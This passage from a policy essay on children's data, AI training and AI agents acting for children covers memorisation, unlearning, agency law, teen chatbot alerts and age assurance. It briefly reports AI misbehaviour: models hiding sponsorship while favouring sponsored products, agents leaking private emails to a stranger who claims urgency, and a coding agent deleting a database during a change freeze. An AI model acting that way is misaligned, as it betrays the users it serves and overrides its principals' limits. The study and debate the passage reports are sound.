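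The models that companies had already trained did not change. Human Rights Watch wrote that these models cannot forget the images, while LAION disputed that models trained on its list could reproduce personal data verbatim. LAION's denial was wrong as a general claim. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Milad Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most-repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and found near-copies of 94 training images. But they had chosen images that were likely to be reproduced, and needed 175 million attempts, so Stable Diffusion is very unlikely to reproduce a photo that one family posted once.

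### Harm to other children

The worst harm that Human Rights Watch describes mostly did not depend on whether the child was in the training data. At least 85 girls in Brazil reported that classmates had used AI tools to turn photos from their social media profiles into sexual images, and about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar fakes. Whoever made the images supplied the girl's photo, so she would have been just as exposed if she had been removed from LAION-5B or her parents had refused every use of her data.

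Human Rights Watch argues that training on real children's photos gives AI tools the ability to make sexual images of children. That is plausible for the photos as a group, but a model trained without any one of them would work equally well. The mix of training data matters more, because a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography can combine the two. The child-safety organisation Thorn therefore asks developers to keep them apart in training. A regulator's rule for developers could affect this, but a parent's decision about one photo does not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

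Victims of recorded abuse can suffer both kinds of harm. Human Rights Watch reports that people have used tools trained on LAION-5B to make new explicit images of survivors whose abuse images were in the data. Training on those images uses a record of a crime against the child, and her small influence on the model could not justify it.

### What children lose when developers leave them out

In *Kid-Whisper* (2024), Ahmed Adel Attia, Jing Liu, Wei Ai and colleagues measured how much less accurate speech software is when children are left out of its training data. They tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of American third- to fifth-grade pupils talking to a virtual science tutor, which is close to Ana's situation. A medium-sized version had a word error rate of 13.23 per cent, or roughly 13 mistakes for every 100 words spoken. After further training on other pupils' recordings,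 the rate fell to 8.61 per cent. A smaller version improved from 13.93 to 9.11 per cent, and the gains carried over to other collections of children's speech.

The original models' error rate is about 3 per cent for adults reading audiobooks, though speech read from a page is easier to transcribe than a child's conversation. Errors matter for a child like Ana because a tutor that mishears a word she read correctly will correct a mistake she did not make.

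Muralidharan and colleagues cite a study of software that uses scans to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. In tests on children, a version trained on children's scans generalised better than one trained on adults'. Muralidharan and colleagues also warn that pooling children's and adults' scans without labelling which are which can make a model less reliable for both.

These gains require data from many children but not from any particular child. If Ana's recordings barely affect the model, then including them puts her at little risk, and leaving them out does almost no harm to other children. A developer who cites the low risk to justify using her recordings must also accept that her refusal does little harm. Refusals do more harm when they cluster, for example if most families who speak a certain dialect refuse and the software then works poorly for their children.

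### What deletion orders required

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy what they built from children's data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that the app had collected children's data without properly notifying parents and obtaining their consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had unlawfully collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. A 2023 settlement over the classroom platform Edmodo included a similar requirement.

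The 2023 settlement over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, went less far because it did not require Amazon to destroy the models it had already trained. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had left written transcripts in some of its databases after parents asked for deletion. The Federal Trade Commission pointed out that children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete children's inactive accounts, and stop creating or improving its models with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

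An order to destroy a model is the strongest remedy regulators have used, but it punishes unlawful collection, so it doesn't help a mother who lawfully agreed to the training and has changed her mind. COPPA lets her have the recordings deleted, but deleting them doesn't change the model already trained on them. Europe's right to erasure also covers data that a company collected lawfully. However, *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) points out that this right is hard to apply when a child's data may be spread across a model's parameters instead of stored in a record that someone can delete.

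### Retraining and unlearning

The sure way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. This can be affordable for a small speech model, but it costs many millions of dollars for the largest language models.

A company can prepare for withdrawals by dividing its data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, as Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). If Ana withdrew, the company would have to retrain only the model trained on the part containing her data. But each model learns from less data, so the combined answers may be less accurate.

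Most machine unlearning methods adjust the finished model to avoid retraining it. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted records, which raises the model's error on them, while training normally on other examples to preserve its general ability. Other methods switch off the parts of the model that seem most responsible for a memorised record. Engineers judge the results largely by what the model still outputs, which recent tests have shown can be misleading.

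Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang, Xiaomin Li and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), measured how much knowledge language models retained after unlearning. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers compressed the models by rounding their numbers to a few values, which people routinely do to run a model on a cheaper computer. Unlearning had changed the numbers so slightly that many of them rounded to the same values as before.

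*Finding DoRI* (2025) describes a similar failure in Stable Diffusion. The researchers took 500 LAION-5B captions known to produce memorised images and applied methods that switch off the parts of the model responsible. They then searched for small changes to the numerical form of the caption that would bring the images back. Against one method, a single step of this search recovered 73 per cent of them. The search failed to produce images that the model had not memorised, so the copies must still have been in the model.

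Further training on other data doesn't reliably erase old records either. Barmina and colleagues compared Comma with a model that other developers made by training it further, mostly on Danish text. Given the same openings, the Danish model copied long passages from Comma's original training collection in 11.4 per cent of its outputs, and Comma did so in 13.6 per cent. A third of the extra training text came from that collection, which probably helped preserve the copies, so this was not a clean test of forgetting.

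Engineers have a better chance if they limit each record's influence from the start. Differential privacy does this by capping how far any one record can move the model's numbers and adding random noise. Its mathematical guarantee is usually stated with two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability of any training outcome with a given record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ.

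Google used this method in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a small language model, with ε at about 2 and a tiny δ. Including one record in the training data could therefore make an outcome at most about seven times as likely. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers a single stretch of text of about a thousand tokens, so a child who recorded fifty lessons would need a guarantee that covered all of them together.

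### What could count as minimal risk

| Use of the child's data | Risk to that child from the model | What a later withdrawal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a tutor to her, within her own account | Very low | Nearly everything, if the company deletes the recordings and her settings |
| Training a speech recogniser on many children | Low, if staff cut out names and private talk | Keeps her out of the next version |
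| Training a diagnostic model on scans without names | Low | Keeps her out of the next version |
| Training an image generator on a few patients' scans | Too high to call minimal | Little, once others have the model |
| Training a public image generator on scraped photos | Usually low for a photo posted once, higher for one that many sites copied | Removes her from the list, but not from existing models |

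The table covers only the model, and for many children the stored files are the greater danger. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on privacy and language models focuses too much on memorisation and neglects more pressing threats, such as how companies collect and keep data. In Ana's case, someone who broke into the partner's servers would get clear recordings of a named child stumbling over words, while someone who attacked the finished recogniser would probably get nothing. An ethics board could honestly call request (b) minimal risk if the partner received recordings without names, trained only a speech recogniser, and deleted the files afterwards. Someone who shares Paul Ramsey's view would still think it wrong to use Ana without her own consent.

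The same recordings would carry a much greater risk in a system that generates speech, because it might learn to speak in Ana's voice. A partner that asks for permission to train "a general speech model" has not told her parents whether the model will generate speech.

Deleting the files would also make it impossible to ask Ana for fresh consent at 18. An independent trustee who held the link to her name until then could also keep the recordings and give the partner access to them for each round of training. If consent were withdrawn, the trustee would leave Ana's recordings out of the next round, and the partner would retire the old model by a date promised in advance. Without this arrangement, the permission form should tell her parents that once training starts, they can have the recordings deleted but cannot remove what the model has learned from them.

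## AI agents that act for a child or another dependant

Ana's mother can refuse to let a company train on her daughter's voice without disrupting Ana's week, but an AI agent acting for Ana can change that week by booking and paying for an appointment or sending a clinic information about her. An agent's principal, the person it should serve, is harder to identify when the agent acts for a dependant, because one person often gives the instructions and another lives with the results.

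### Who the principal is

| Who gives the instructions | Principal | Whose interests are at stake | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy of 14 who wants a second-hand bicycle | The boy | His, and those of whoever pays | The boy, or a parent who controls the account or the money |
| Ana's mother, who wants a speech assessment for Ana | Her mother, acting for Ana | Ana's | Her mother; Ana can only object |
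| A clinic that wants to fill cancelled appointments | The clinic | The patients' as well as the clinic's | The clinic's staff; a parent can only turn down the offer |

A child who uses an AI agent is its principal, much as an adult would be. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a purchase an agent makes for a child is no more binding than one the child makes directly. Teenagers can already delegate tasks to agents. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists two settings that let the company's agent, ChatGPT Work, browse public websites and connect to online services from a teenager's account. Both are on by default, and a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can turn them off.

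People can easily mistake a clinic's or school's agent for their own. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how far agency law fits software, gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's agent for a cheap seat. However helpful the agent is, it acts for the airline, and the traveller is at best a third party. Ana's mother is in the same position when the clinic's agent offers her a Thursday appointment. She can expect it to be truthful, but not to tell her about a better clinic nearby.

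A parent who instructs an agent to act for her child is herself a surrogate, so she cannot give the agent more authority than she has. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to let an agent operate her online account as revocable, limited in scope and no broader than her own permissions. The paper is about adults and platforms, but the last condition suits surrogates well. If a court has barred a father from making medical decisions for his daughter, he does not regain that power just because his agent can log in to the clinic's website.

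The harder case is a parent who has the authority and uses it against the child. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who represents a guardian and learns that the guardian is acting against the interests of the person in their care may have an obligation to prevent or correct the misconduct. The lawyer still follows the guardian's instructions, but not all of them. An agent designed on the same principle would book the assessment for Ana's father but refuse to search her chats with the tutor for remarks he could use against her mother in a custody case.

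### What the law expects of a human agent

In American law, an agency relationship begins when one person shows that she wants another to act for her, under her control, and the other agrees. Within that authority, the agent's acts commit the principal. If an assistant follows instructions and accepts an appointment with a cancellation fee, the principal owes the fee. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, concentrate on four duties that the agent owes in return:

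- loyalty, which means acting only for the principal, taking no secret commission, and serving several principals only if all of them give informed consent;
- disclosure of facts that matter to the task;
- care, or the competence that people can expect of a similar agent;
- obedience to lawful instructions and to the limits of the authority.

A human assistant hired by Ana's mother to find a clinic would have to tell her if one of the clinics was also paying him. If he didn't, she could claim that money from him.

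These duties assume that the principal can identify one agent who makes the decisions. Ana's mother cannot do that with software. The tutoring company probably rents a language model that another firm trained, adds instructions she never sees, and connects the result to a booking service. Her request is the last of several influences on the agent's actions. Cheong and colleagues conclude that nobody in this chain fits the legal role of agent and that the software cannot fulfil the duties itself. It has no money or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter it.

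They also cite evidence that AI systems already behave in ways that would breach the duty of loyalty. In a test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Leaked guidelines showed that Meta had chosen to let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Outsiders can also exploit an agent. In another study, agents handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and similar information after someone other than the owner said the matter was urgent. A stranger claiming to be a nurse at Ana's clinic might get her records in the same way.

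One response is to put the duties on companies. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the firm providing the service would have to be the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of agents, especially in fields like health care and finance. They think disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because a user may never see the options the agent passed over. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and bar them from letting an agent benefit them at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

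These proposals protect the user, who in Ana's case is her mother. A duty of loyalty to her mother would stop the agent from favouring a clinic that pays commission, but it would not protect Ana if her mother's instructions harmed her. Trust law offers a better model for dependants. A trustee manages money provided by one person but owes the main duties to the person who will benefit from it. Legislators could similarly let a parent instruct the agent but require the company to owe a duty to the child as well.

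The law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl doubt that agency law should govern software directly. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they treat it as a list of harms for engineers to design against. Software can have firmer limits than a human assistant, because an AI agent can do only what its interfaces accept. If a clinic's system lets outsiders reserve a slot but not authorise treatment, the agent cannot authorise treatment, whatever anyone tells it. Such limits restrict an agent's authority well but do little to keep it loyal, since the same interface will accept a booking at the best clinic or at one that pays for referrals. Desai and Riedl agree that computer science lacks an account of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train models with those duties in mind.

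### Booking Ana's assessment

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents involving AI agents. It found that what people could see, stop or undo depended on both the underlying model and how much the agent did between the points where a person was involved. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards.

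In request (c), an agent would book a speech assessment based on the tutor's records of Ana stumbling over certain sounds. The agent may report this to her mother and offer to look for a clinic. It should not contact clinics first, because that would tell strangers about a problem Ana may not have. Even after further training on pupils' voices, one speech recogniser got about nine words in a hundred wrong, so some of the recorded stumbles may be recognition errors.

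If Ana's mother agrees, the agent can search without Ana's name, using only her age, the area, the insurer and the days that suit. It should list the clinics it rejected, with reasons, and say whether any of them pays the tutoring company. Her mother can let it choose the appointment by telling it to take any afternoon except Thursday within ten miles of home. A reservation she can cancel for free is easy to undo, but the agent should ask her again if the clinic wants a deposit or Ana's name.

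The intake form needs more care, because the agent cannot take back what the clinic has read. The agent can copy Ana's age and insurance details from what her mother has entered. If her mother approves, it may add a summary of the sounds, labelled as the output of reading software so that no therapist mistakes it for a clinical finding. Her parents have to answer the questions about her hearing and early development, unless they have given the agent a document with the answers. The agent should leave a question blank if it has no answer, since a plausible guess about when Ana first spoke could mislead the therapist.

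The family questions also involve other people's privacy. Ana may have told the tutor that her brother stumbled over the same sound until he was ten. That could help the therapist, but it is information about another child, and it came from a nine-year-old during a reading lesson, so the agent should not enter it. Ana's mother may decide to enter it. She may also want to explain that Ana speaks another language with her grandmother, which a therapist has to consider before calling an unusual sound a disorder.

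Ana's mother or father must then sign the form. Paediatricians accept that parents may authorise another adult, such as a grandparent, to consent to a child's routine care, and state law governs who can hold that power. The arrangement works because a grandmother in the consulting room can see that Ana is frightened, ask what a test is for and say no. A parent can delegate searching, scheduling and copying to software, but a person should decide whether Ana needs the assessment, what the family reveals and whether any treatment follows.

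Too many requests for approval would defeat their purpose. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people whose job is to check automated recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. Two careful approvals, one before Ana's name leaves the family's account and one at the signature, would protect her better than ten hasty ones. The clinic should then send its report to her parents, who can decide whether to share it with the tutoring company.

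### An agent's click as parental consent

A parent who delegates the booking to an agent might also expect it to handle the consent screens. For parental consent, COPPA requires a method reasonably calculated, given available technology, to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. An agent's click shows only that somebody started the agent on that account, so under the rule's wording the click alone should not count.

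The established checks for parental consent become less reliable once agents are common. A 12-year-old could ask an agent on the family computer to complete a card payment if it has access to the mother's saved card, and the agent could probably also answer multiple-choice questions designed to be too hard for a child that age. A check that compares a parent's face with an identity document is harder to delegate to an agent. Because the test of whether a method is reasonable refers to available technology, a method that was reasonable when a child had to cheat unaided may no longer be reasonable.

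Even if a company could prove that Ana's mother had authorised the agent, she would still have to make the decision about Ana's data herself. The Federal Trade Commission requires a distinct affirmative act before a company discloses a child's data to others for AI training. An instruction to accept whatever Ana's apps need would defeat the purpose of that requirement, because her mother would never have considered the question. An agent can safely follow a standing instruction to refuse, because Ana's data stays where it is and her mother can change her mind later. It should refer any request that needs consent back to the parent.

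Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under European contract law an AI agent has no legal will of its own, so the person consenting is always a human being. The agent's act generally binds the user only within the authority she gave it. The European Union is also introducing digital identity wallets that can carry official proof of such authority, for example that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. A similar proof could show that an agent acts for someone with parental responsibility, but not whether that person had considered the particular use.

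### What a teenager tells the system

The interests of parent and child can conflict most sharply over what the system keeps private. A 15-year-old girl might ask a chatbot about abortion or tell it that she has been cutting herself, and most parents would want to know at least about the cutting.

Doctors have had to decide for decades whether to tell parents what a child confides. In 2006 Sue Axon asked the High Court in England to rule that doctors should normally tell parents before advising a girl under 16 about abortion. She lost, because the judge followed *Gillick* and held that a competent girl is entitled to confidentiality. Confidentiality also appears to affect whether teenagers seek help. For a randomised trial published in 1997, Carol Ford, Susan Millstein and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 Californian pupils. When the doctor did not mention confidentiality,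 53 per cent said they would return for future care, compared with 62 per cent when the doctor promised confidentiality except in cases of danger and 72 per cent when the promise had no exceptions. The pupils were imagining a doctor, not using a chatbot, but the trial suggests that alerting parents may discourage some teenagers from seeking help, and that promising confidentiality while honestly explaining its limits still makes some more willing to seek it.

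OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT from age 13. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, says that the company places anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18, in a version with extra protections. A parent who links accounts can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn features off, but cannot read the conversations. If software detects signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case and may alert the parent. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) reports that the alerts leave out specific details of the conversations, and quotes the company's view that a false alarm is better than staying silent. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, describes a second alert to parents, for teenagers who break the rules on violence. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI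 Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised alerts about eating disorders at the August launch.

The rules for linking accounts affect confidentiality. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent finds out if the teenager does. A teenager can link with only one parent at a time, which is a problem if she fears that parent. OpenAI's help page on parental controls lists no exception for this case.

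The alerts may also not arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the supposed parents. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, which would give it a reason to be lenient, but it rated the product an unacceptable risk. A parent who assumes a child is safe because no alert has come could be worse off than a parent without the alert feature, and the teenager has accepted less privacy in return for protection that may not work.

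A child under 13 with a supervised Google account can use Google's chatbot, Gemini, only if a parent switches it on, and Google emails the parent when the child first uses it. EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* describes a button that connects a user in distress to a crisis service by chat, call or text, as well as limits meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors.

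Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. Its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the mobile app enforces this with age information from app stores, which some US states now require the stores to share. Since July 2026 the company has also been able to ask consumers to verify their age or identity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). But other firms can build products for children on Anthropic's models, and its *Usage Policy* has additional guidelines for products that serve minors and for agents. Ana's tutor could run on Claude even though Ana could not open a Claude account, and her family would then deal with the tutoring company's privacy rules.

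From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to notify a linked parent, offer a crisis line, or do both when a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm. The text in GovBuddy also includes two protections for the child that OpenAI's help page does not promise. Companies must tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may hear about a risk, and tell the child when they notify the parent.

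The choice protects confidentiality less than it seems to. If a company knows from a child's conversations that she has seriously harmed herself, it must notify a parent where practicable, even if it previously offered her only the crisis line. The earlier provision makes an exception for parents who might seriously harm the child, but the later one does not repeat it. Parents also keep their right under California's privacy act to request a child's personal information, which could include the conversations.

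Companies should offer the crisis line every time, and should also tell a parent when the danger is imminent, unless there is reason to think the parent is part of it. A person should make that judgement. Companies will be tempted to offer only the line, because it needs no judgement about whether a parent is dangerous and works for a child with no linked account. But the line does nothing for a girl who will not call, whereas a parent can lock away the pills and sit with her. Questions about contraception, religion or sexuality fall well short of imminent danger, and a parent should get no alert about them.

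Unlike chatbots, agents take actions that can reveal a child's private affairs to a parent. If a 15-year-old girl asks an agent to book an appointment at a sexual health clinic, the booking may appear in the family calendar, in a shared inbox or on her mother's card statement, so her mother could learn about it even if the company never alerts her. Before booking, the agent should tell the girl who will be able to see the appointment.

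### Adults who need help to decide

Researchers have begun to test agents that would speak for adults, starting with advance care planning, in which people set out the treatment they would want if they later lost capacity. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, built a prototype on a large language model and asked 15 people aged 40 or over to train it as their proxy. Each person entered their preferences, then compared their own decision about resuscitation with the agent's in five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life while relatives disagree. The decisions matched 86.7 per cent of the time.

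This figure is high, but the test was small and favourable, because the participants had just told the agent what they wanted and none of them was facing the decision. Their ideas about the agent's role are more useful. Some wanted only a tool to help them think, while others imagined a legal proxy, or a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that learns a person's values over time and presents them in conversations with family and doctors. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so without an agent, a stranger may end up deciding for some people.

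The agent could speak for these adults because they had trained it while competent and could correct it. A nine-year-old cannot authorise a proxy in that way, and software that predicts what she would want as an adult has the same problems as preference predictors. A 15-year-old with a long illness is much closer to the adults in the workshops. She could tell an AI advocate what matters to her, check how it presents her case and use it when she is too tired to argue with her doctors.

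Disabled people's organisations have questioned whether anyone should ever decide for an adult. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to give them the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty called on governments to replace surrogate decision-making with supported decision-making. In supported decision-making, the adult makes the decision herself, and people she chooses explain the options, help her compare them and help her tell others what she wants.

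Jenny Hatch, a Virginian woman with Down syndrome, became the best-known American example of supported decision-making. Her mother and stepfather sought guardianship, and she was living in a group home against her wishes. In 2013 a judge let her live with two friends of her choice, who would be her guardians for one year and help her learn to make her own decisions. In 2015 Texas passed the first state law recognising supported decision-making agreements. But supporters can steer the person they help, and somebody still has to decide for a patient in a coma. The UN committee says the decision in such cases should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, which is close to substituted judgment.

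An AI agent could be a good supporter because it can put a clinic's letter into plain words, repeat an explanation as often as needed and help someone write down a question before an appointment. For older children, this role is a better model than the proxy, because the agent would help a 14-year-old understand the assessment and tell her parents and the therapist what she thinks. Ireland's law for adults also has a middle level, at which the person and a co-decision-maker decide together. This is similar to the Dutch rule for medical research, which requires consent from both a parent and a child of 12 or over.

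The treaty presumes that a disabled adult can make decisions, but young children often cannot because of their age. A disabled adult can also choose a supporter and dismiss one who pushes too hard, whereas a teenager usually gets an agent that her parents or school selected, with settings they control. She can treat it as her supporter only if she can see those settings and turn to someone else.

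### When a parent is neglectful or absent

Some children have no adult who would book the assessment. If the tutor has reported Ana's difficulty six times and nobody has opened the messages, an agent that books it anyway may look like the better guardian, because forgetfulness, drinking or a lost letter won't stop it from acting. Neglect is the most common kind of child maltreatment in American government reports, so defenders of parental permission can't dismiss the case as rare.

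An agent can help parents without taking over the decision. It can write in their own language, offer an evening appointment, find a free clinic and ask whether they would like the school to help. Many parents who seem neglectful may need exactly this. Others have good reasons for not replying. Ana's mother may work nights, or may have taken her to a therapist last year without telling the reading app. Comparing a reliable agent with a neglectful parent assumes that someone has already worked out which parents are neglectful. That judgement is difficult, and a child's twenty minutes a day on a reading app provide poor evidence for it.

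Even when a parent has clearly failed, the power to decide for a child should not pass to whoever holds her data. American special education law has a better approach. When a school cannot find a child's parents, or she is a ward of the state, officials must ensure she has a surrogate parent for decisions about her special education. The surrogate must have the knowledge to represent her and no conflicting interest, and may not work for an agency involved in her education or care. A company that sells reading software to the school has a conflicting interest, and its AI agent cannot sit with the child during an assessment or judge whether therapy is making her miserable.

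If the tutor's records suggest neglect, the company should report its concern to someone at the school whose job includes child protection, and that person should look into it before anyone treats the family as neglectful. Once a child has a surrogate parent, the agent can help with the search, the calendar and the routine parts of the form, as it would for Ana's mother.

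## Where consent fails across millions of children

A court or school district can appoint a surrogate for one girl whose parents have disappeared, but nobody can do that for ten million children. Yet a company with ten million young users makes choices for all of them whenever it trains a model or changes how its agent books appointments. The doctors and judges who worked out the standards for surrogates could assume that they knew who the patient was, that the surrogate usually knew the patient, and that the proposal was a single act, such as an operation, that somebody could call off. These conditions fail as the numbers grow, and each failure weakens some views about whose agreement counts more than it weakens others.

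### Finding out who is a child

Websites can't tell a user's age from an account alone, so companies turn to age assurance. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as any method of establishing how old an online user is, or which side of an age limit they are on. It can be as simple as a box for a birth date, which Ana can get past by entering her mother's. COPPA's rule still lets a service with a mixed audience rely on that box, because the Federal Trade Commission decided in 2025 that it lacked the evidence to evaluate stricter checks.

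Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as Eichen and Leong explain, an operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. It then sends apps a signal that puts the user in one of four age brackets, divided at 13, 16 and 18. Any developer who gets the signal is treated as knowing the user's bracket. The signal reveals little about the user, and the app doesn't have to photograph anyone. But it gives the account owner's age bracket, so a nine-year-old using her mother's phone will look like an adult to the app.

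The signal may also be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. For such cases, California's attorney general has proposed accepting facial analysis, government identification, or cryptographic techniques that reveal only whether someone is a minor. A user's own statement of age would not be enough.

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age from a picture without identifying them. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a program that finds the face in the picture and checks that a living person is in front of the camera. A model trained on faces of known age then produces the estimate. Because the estimate is rough, services compare it with a "challenge age" above the legal limit. For a limit of 18 the usual challenge age is 25, and anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way.

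The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an open test of these programs. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) used photos from American immigration offices to measure how often the programs judged a minor to be 25 or over. The figures below are from the August 2025 version, which covers 33 programs. NIST has tested newer ones since.

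| Real age | Most accurate program at 17 | Middle-ranked program at 17 | Least accurate program at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 33.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 7.8% | 52.2% |

These averages hide large differences between groups. One of the better programs passed 17 per cent of the 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and almost none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The most accurate program in the table would also send 14 per cent of adults to a second check. On a service with 50 million adult users, seven million people would need to find a bank card or a passport.

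Identity documents are more precise but more intrusive. The Reason Foundation, which opposes the CHATBOT Act, warns that companies would have to store documents or biometric data, exposing children to identity theft and data breaches and ending anonymous use for adults. A photo for age estimation is less intrusive because the company can delete it at once, though families have to trust that it does. Documents are also a poor way to recognise children, because few nine-year-olds have one.

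The age limits in consent laws are harder to enforce than a limit of 18. COPPA's protections stop at 13, and European countries let children consent on their own at ages from 13 to 16. NIST tested age-estimation software on children's visa photos taken in Mexico. The most accurate program at each age was off by an average of 1.0 years for nine-year-olds, 1.5 years for 12-year-olds and 2.2 years for 17-year-olds. Software that accurate would seldom mistake Ana for a teenager, but it would often mistake a 12-year-old for one. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found far fewer tools that can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than tools that can tell minors from adults.

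These errors weaken parental permission most, because a company cannot ask a parent until it knows that it is dealing with a child. Even a perfect age check would not identify the parent. The errors affect fixed limits least, since those limits can cover everyone, as Adam's Law allows. A child whose picture a developer has scraped from a family blog never goes through an age check.

### How many parents would really decide

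Suppose a company has ten million accounts that belong to children and wants to train on their recordings. A parent makes an informed decision only if the company recognises that the user is a child, reaches the parent, and explains the request clearly enough for the parent to understand. All three shares in this table are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed share | Accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that belong to children | | 10,000,000 |
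| The company recognises the user as a child | 80% | 8,000,000 |
| The company reaches a parent | 50% | 4,000,000 |
| The parent understands the request | 25% | 1,000,000 |

Each share applies only to the accounts left after the previous step, so the shares can be multiplied. The 80 per cent allows for children using an adult's device and for errors near the age limit. The 50 per cent is a guess. The 25 per cent is close to the share of American adults who answered more than nine of 17 questions correctly in Turow and colleagues' quiz on data practices.

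If every parent the company reached said yes, it could lawfully train on four million children's recordings, with informed permission for a quarter of them. The data might also include two million children the company had mistaken for adults, in which case a parent would have understood the request for only one in six of the children recorded. Another four million would be left out because nobody answered, which protects their data but may deprive them of the lessons.

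If better age checks let the company recognise every child and nothing else changed, informed decisions would rise only from 1 million to 1.25 million. Reaching every parent instead would raise them to 2 million, and asking a question that every parent understood would raise them to 4 million. Legislators have put a lot of effort into age checks lately, but these figures suggest that a clearer question would do more for parental permission. Age checks are still worth having for other reasons, such as keeping sexual chatbots away from children.

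### Permission stops at the first company

A parent who agrees to a child's operation can talk to the surgeon, but a child's data can pass through several companies the parent has never heard of. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed extending COPPA's duties to more of these companies. The rule already covered companies that knew they were collecting information directly from the users of another firm's children's service, for example through an advertising tool inside a game. The agency wanted to delete the word "directly" so that the rule would also cover companies that knowingly received the information second-hand.

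Supporters said the proposal would close a loophole, but most commenters opposed it. Some pointed out that a recipient has no contact with the child or parent and can hardly tell whether the first company asked parents properly. Others argued that the statute covers only collection from a child. One group thought that restricting what companies may receive raised free-speech problems.

The agency kept the word because few commenters had supported the change, and it was unclear how a firm with no relationship to a family could notify a parent and get her consent. The agency also thought its other amendments made the change unnecessary, since parents must now agree separately to most disclosures to third parties. The original service also remains liable. Many companies attach a signal marking the data as a child's, and a company that receives the signal is directly liable.

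A data broker is the wrong party to get consent from Ana's mother, because it would first have to find out who she was, which means collecting more about the family. Congress could still limit what indirect recipients do with children's data without making them ask for permission.

A signal attached to a recording is also lost when a model is trained on that recording. If the partner in request (b) trains its general speech model on Ana's recordings and later sells the model, the buyer gets a file of numbers with no record that Ana's mother agreed to one use and not another. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a platform that gathers consent and sells the data to a developer, which then licenses its model to others. Each company can assume that another is responsible for the terms of the original agreement. Companies later in the chain often lack the training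 data, so they could not find the people to ask them again.

Refusing permission at the start still works in such a chain, because recordings that never leave the tutoring company cannot reach a fifth firm, but withdrawing permission later does not. So the right to withdraw can justify relying on parental permission only if the chain is short or a trustee controls access to the recordings.

### What other families' permission gives away

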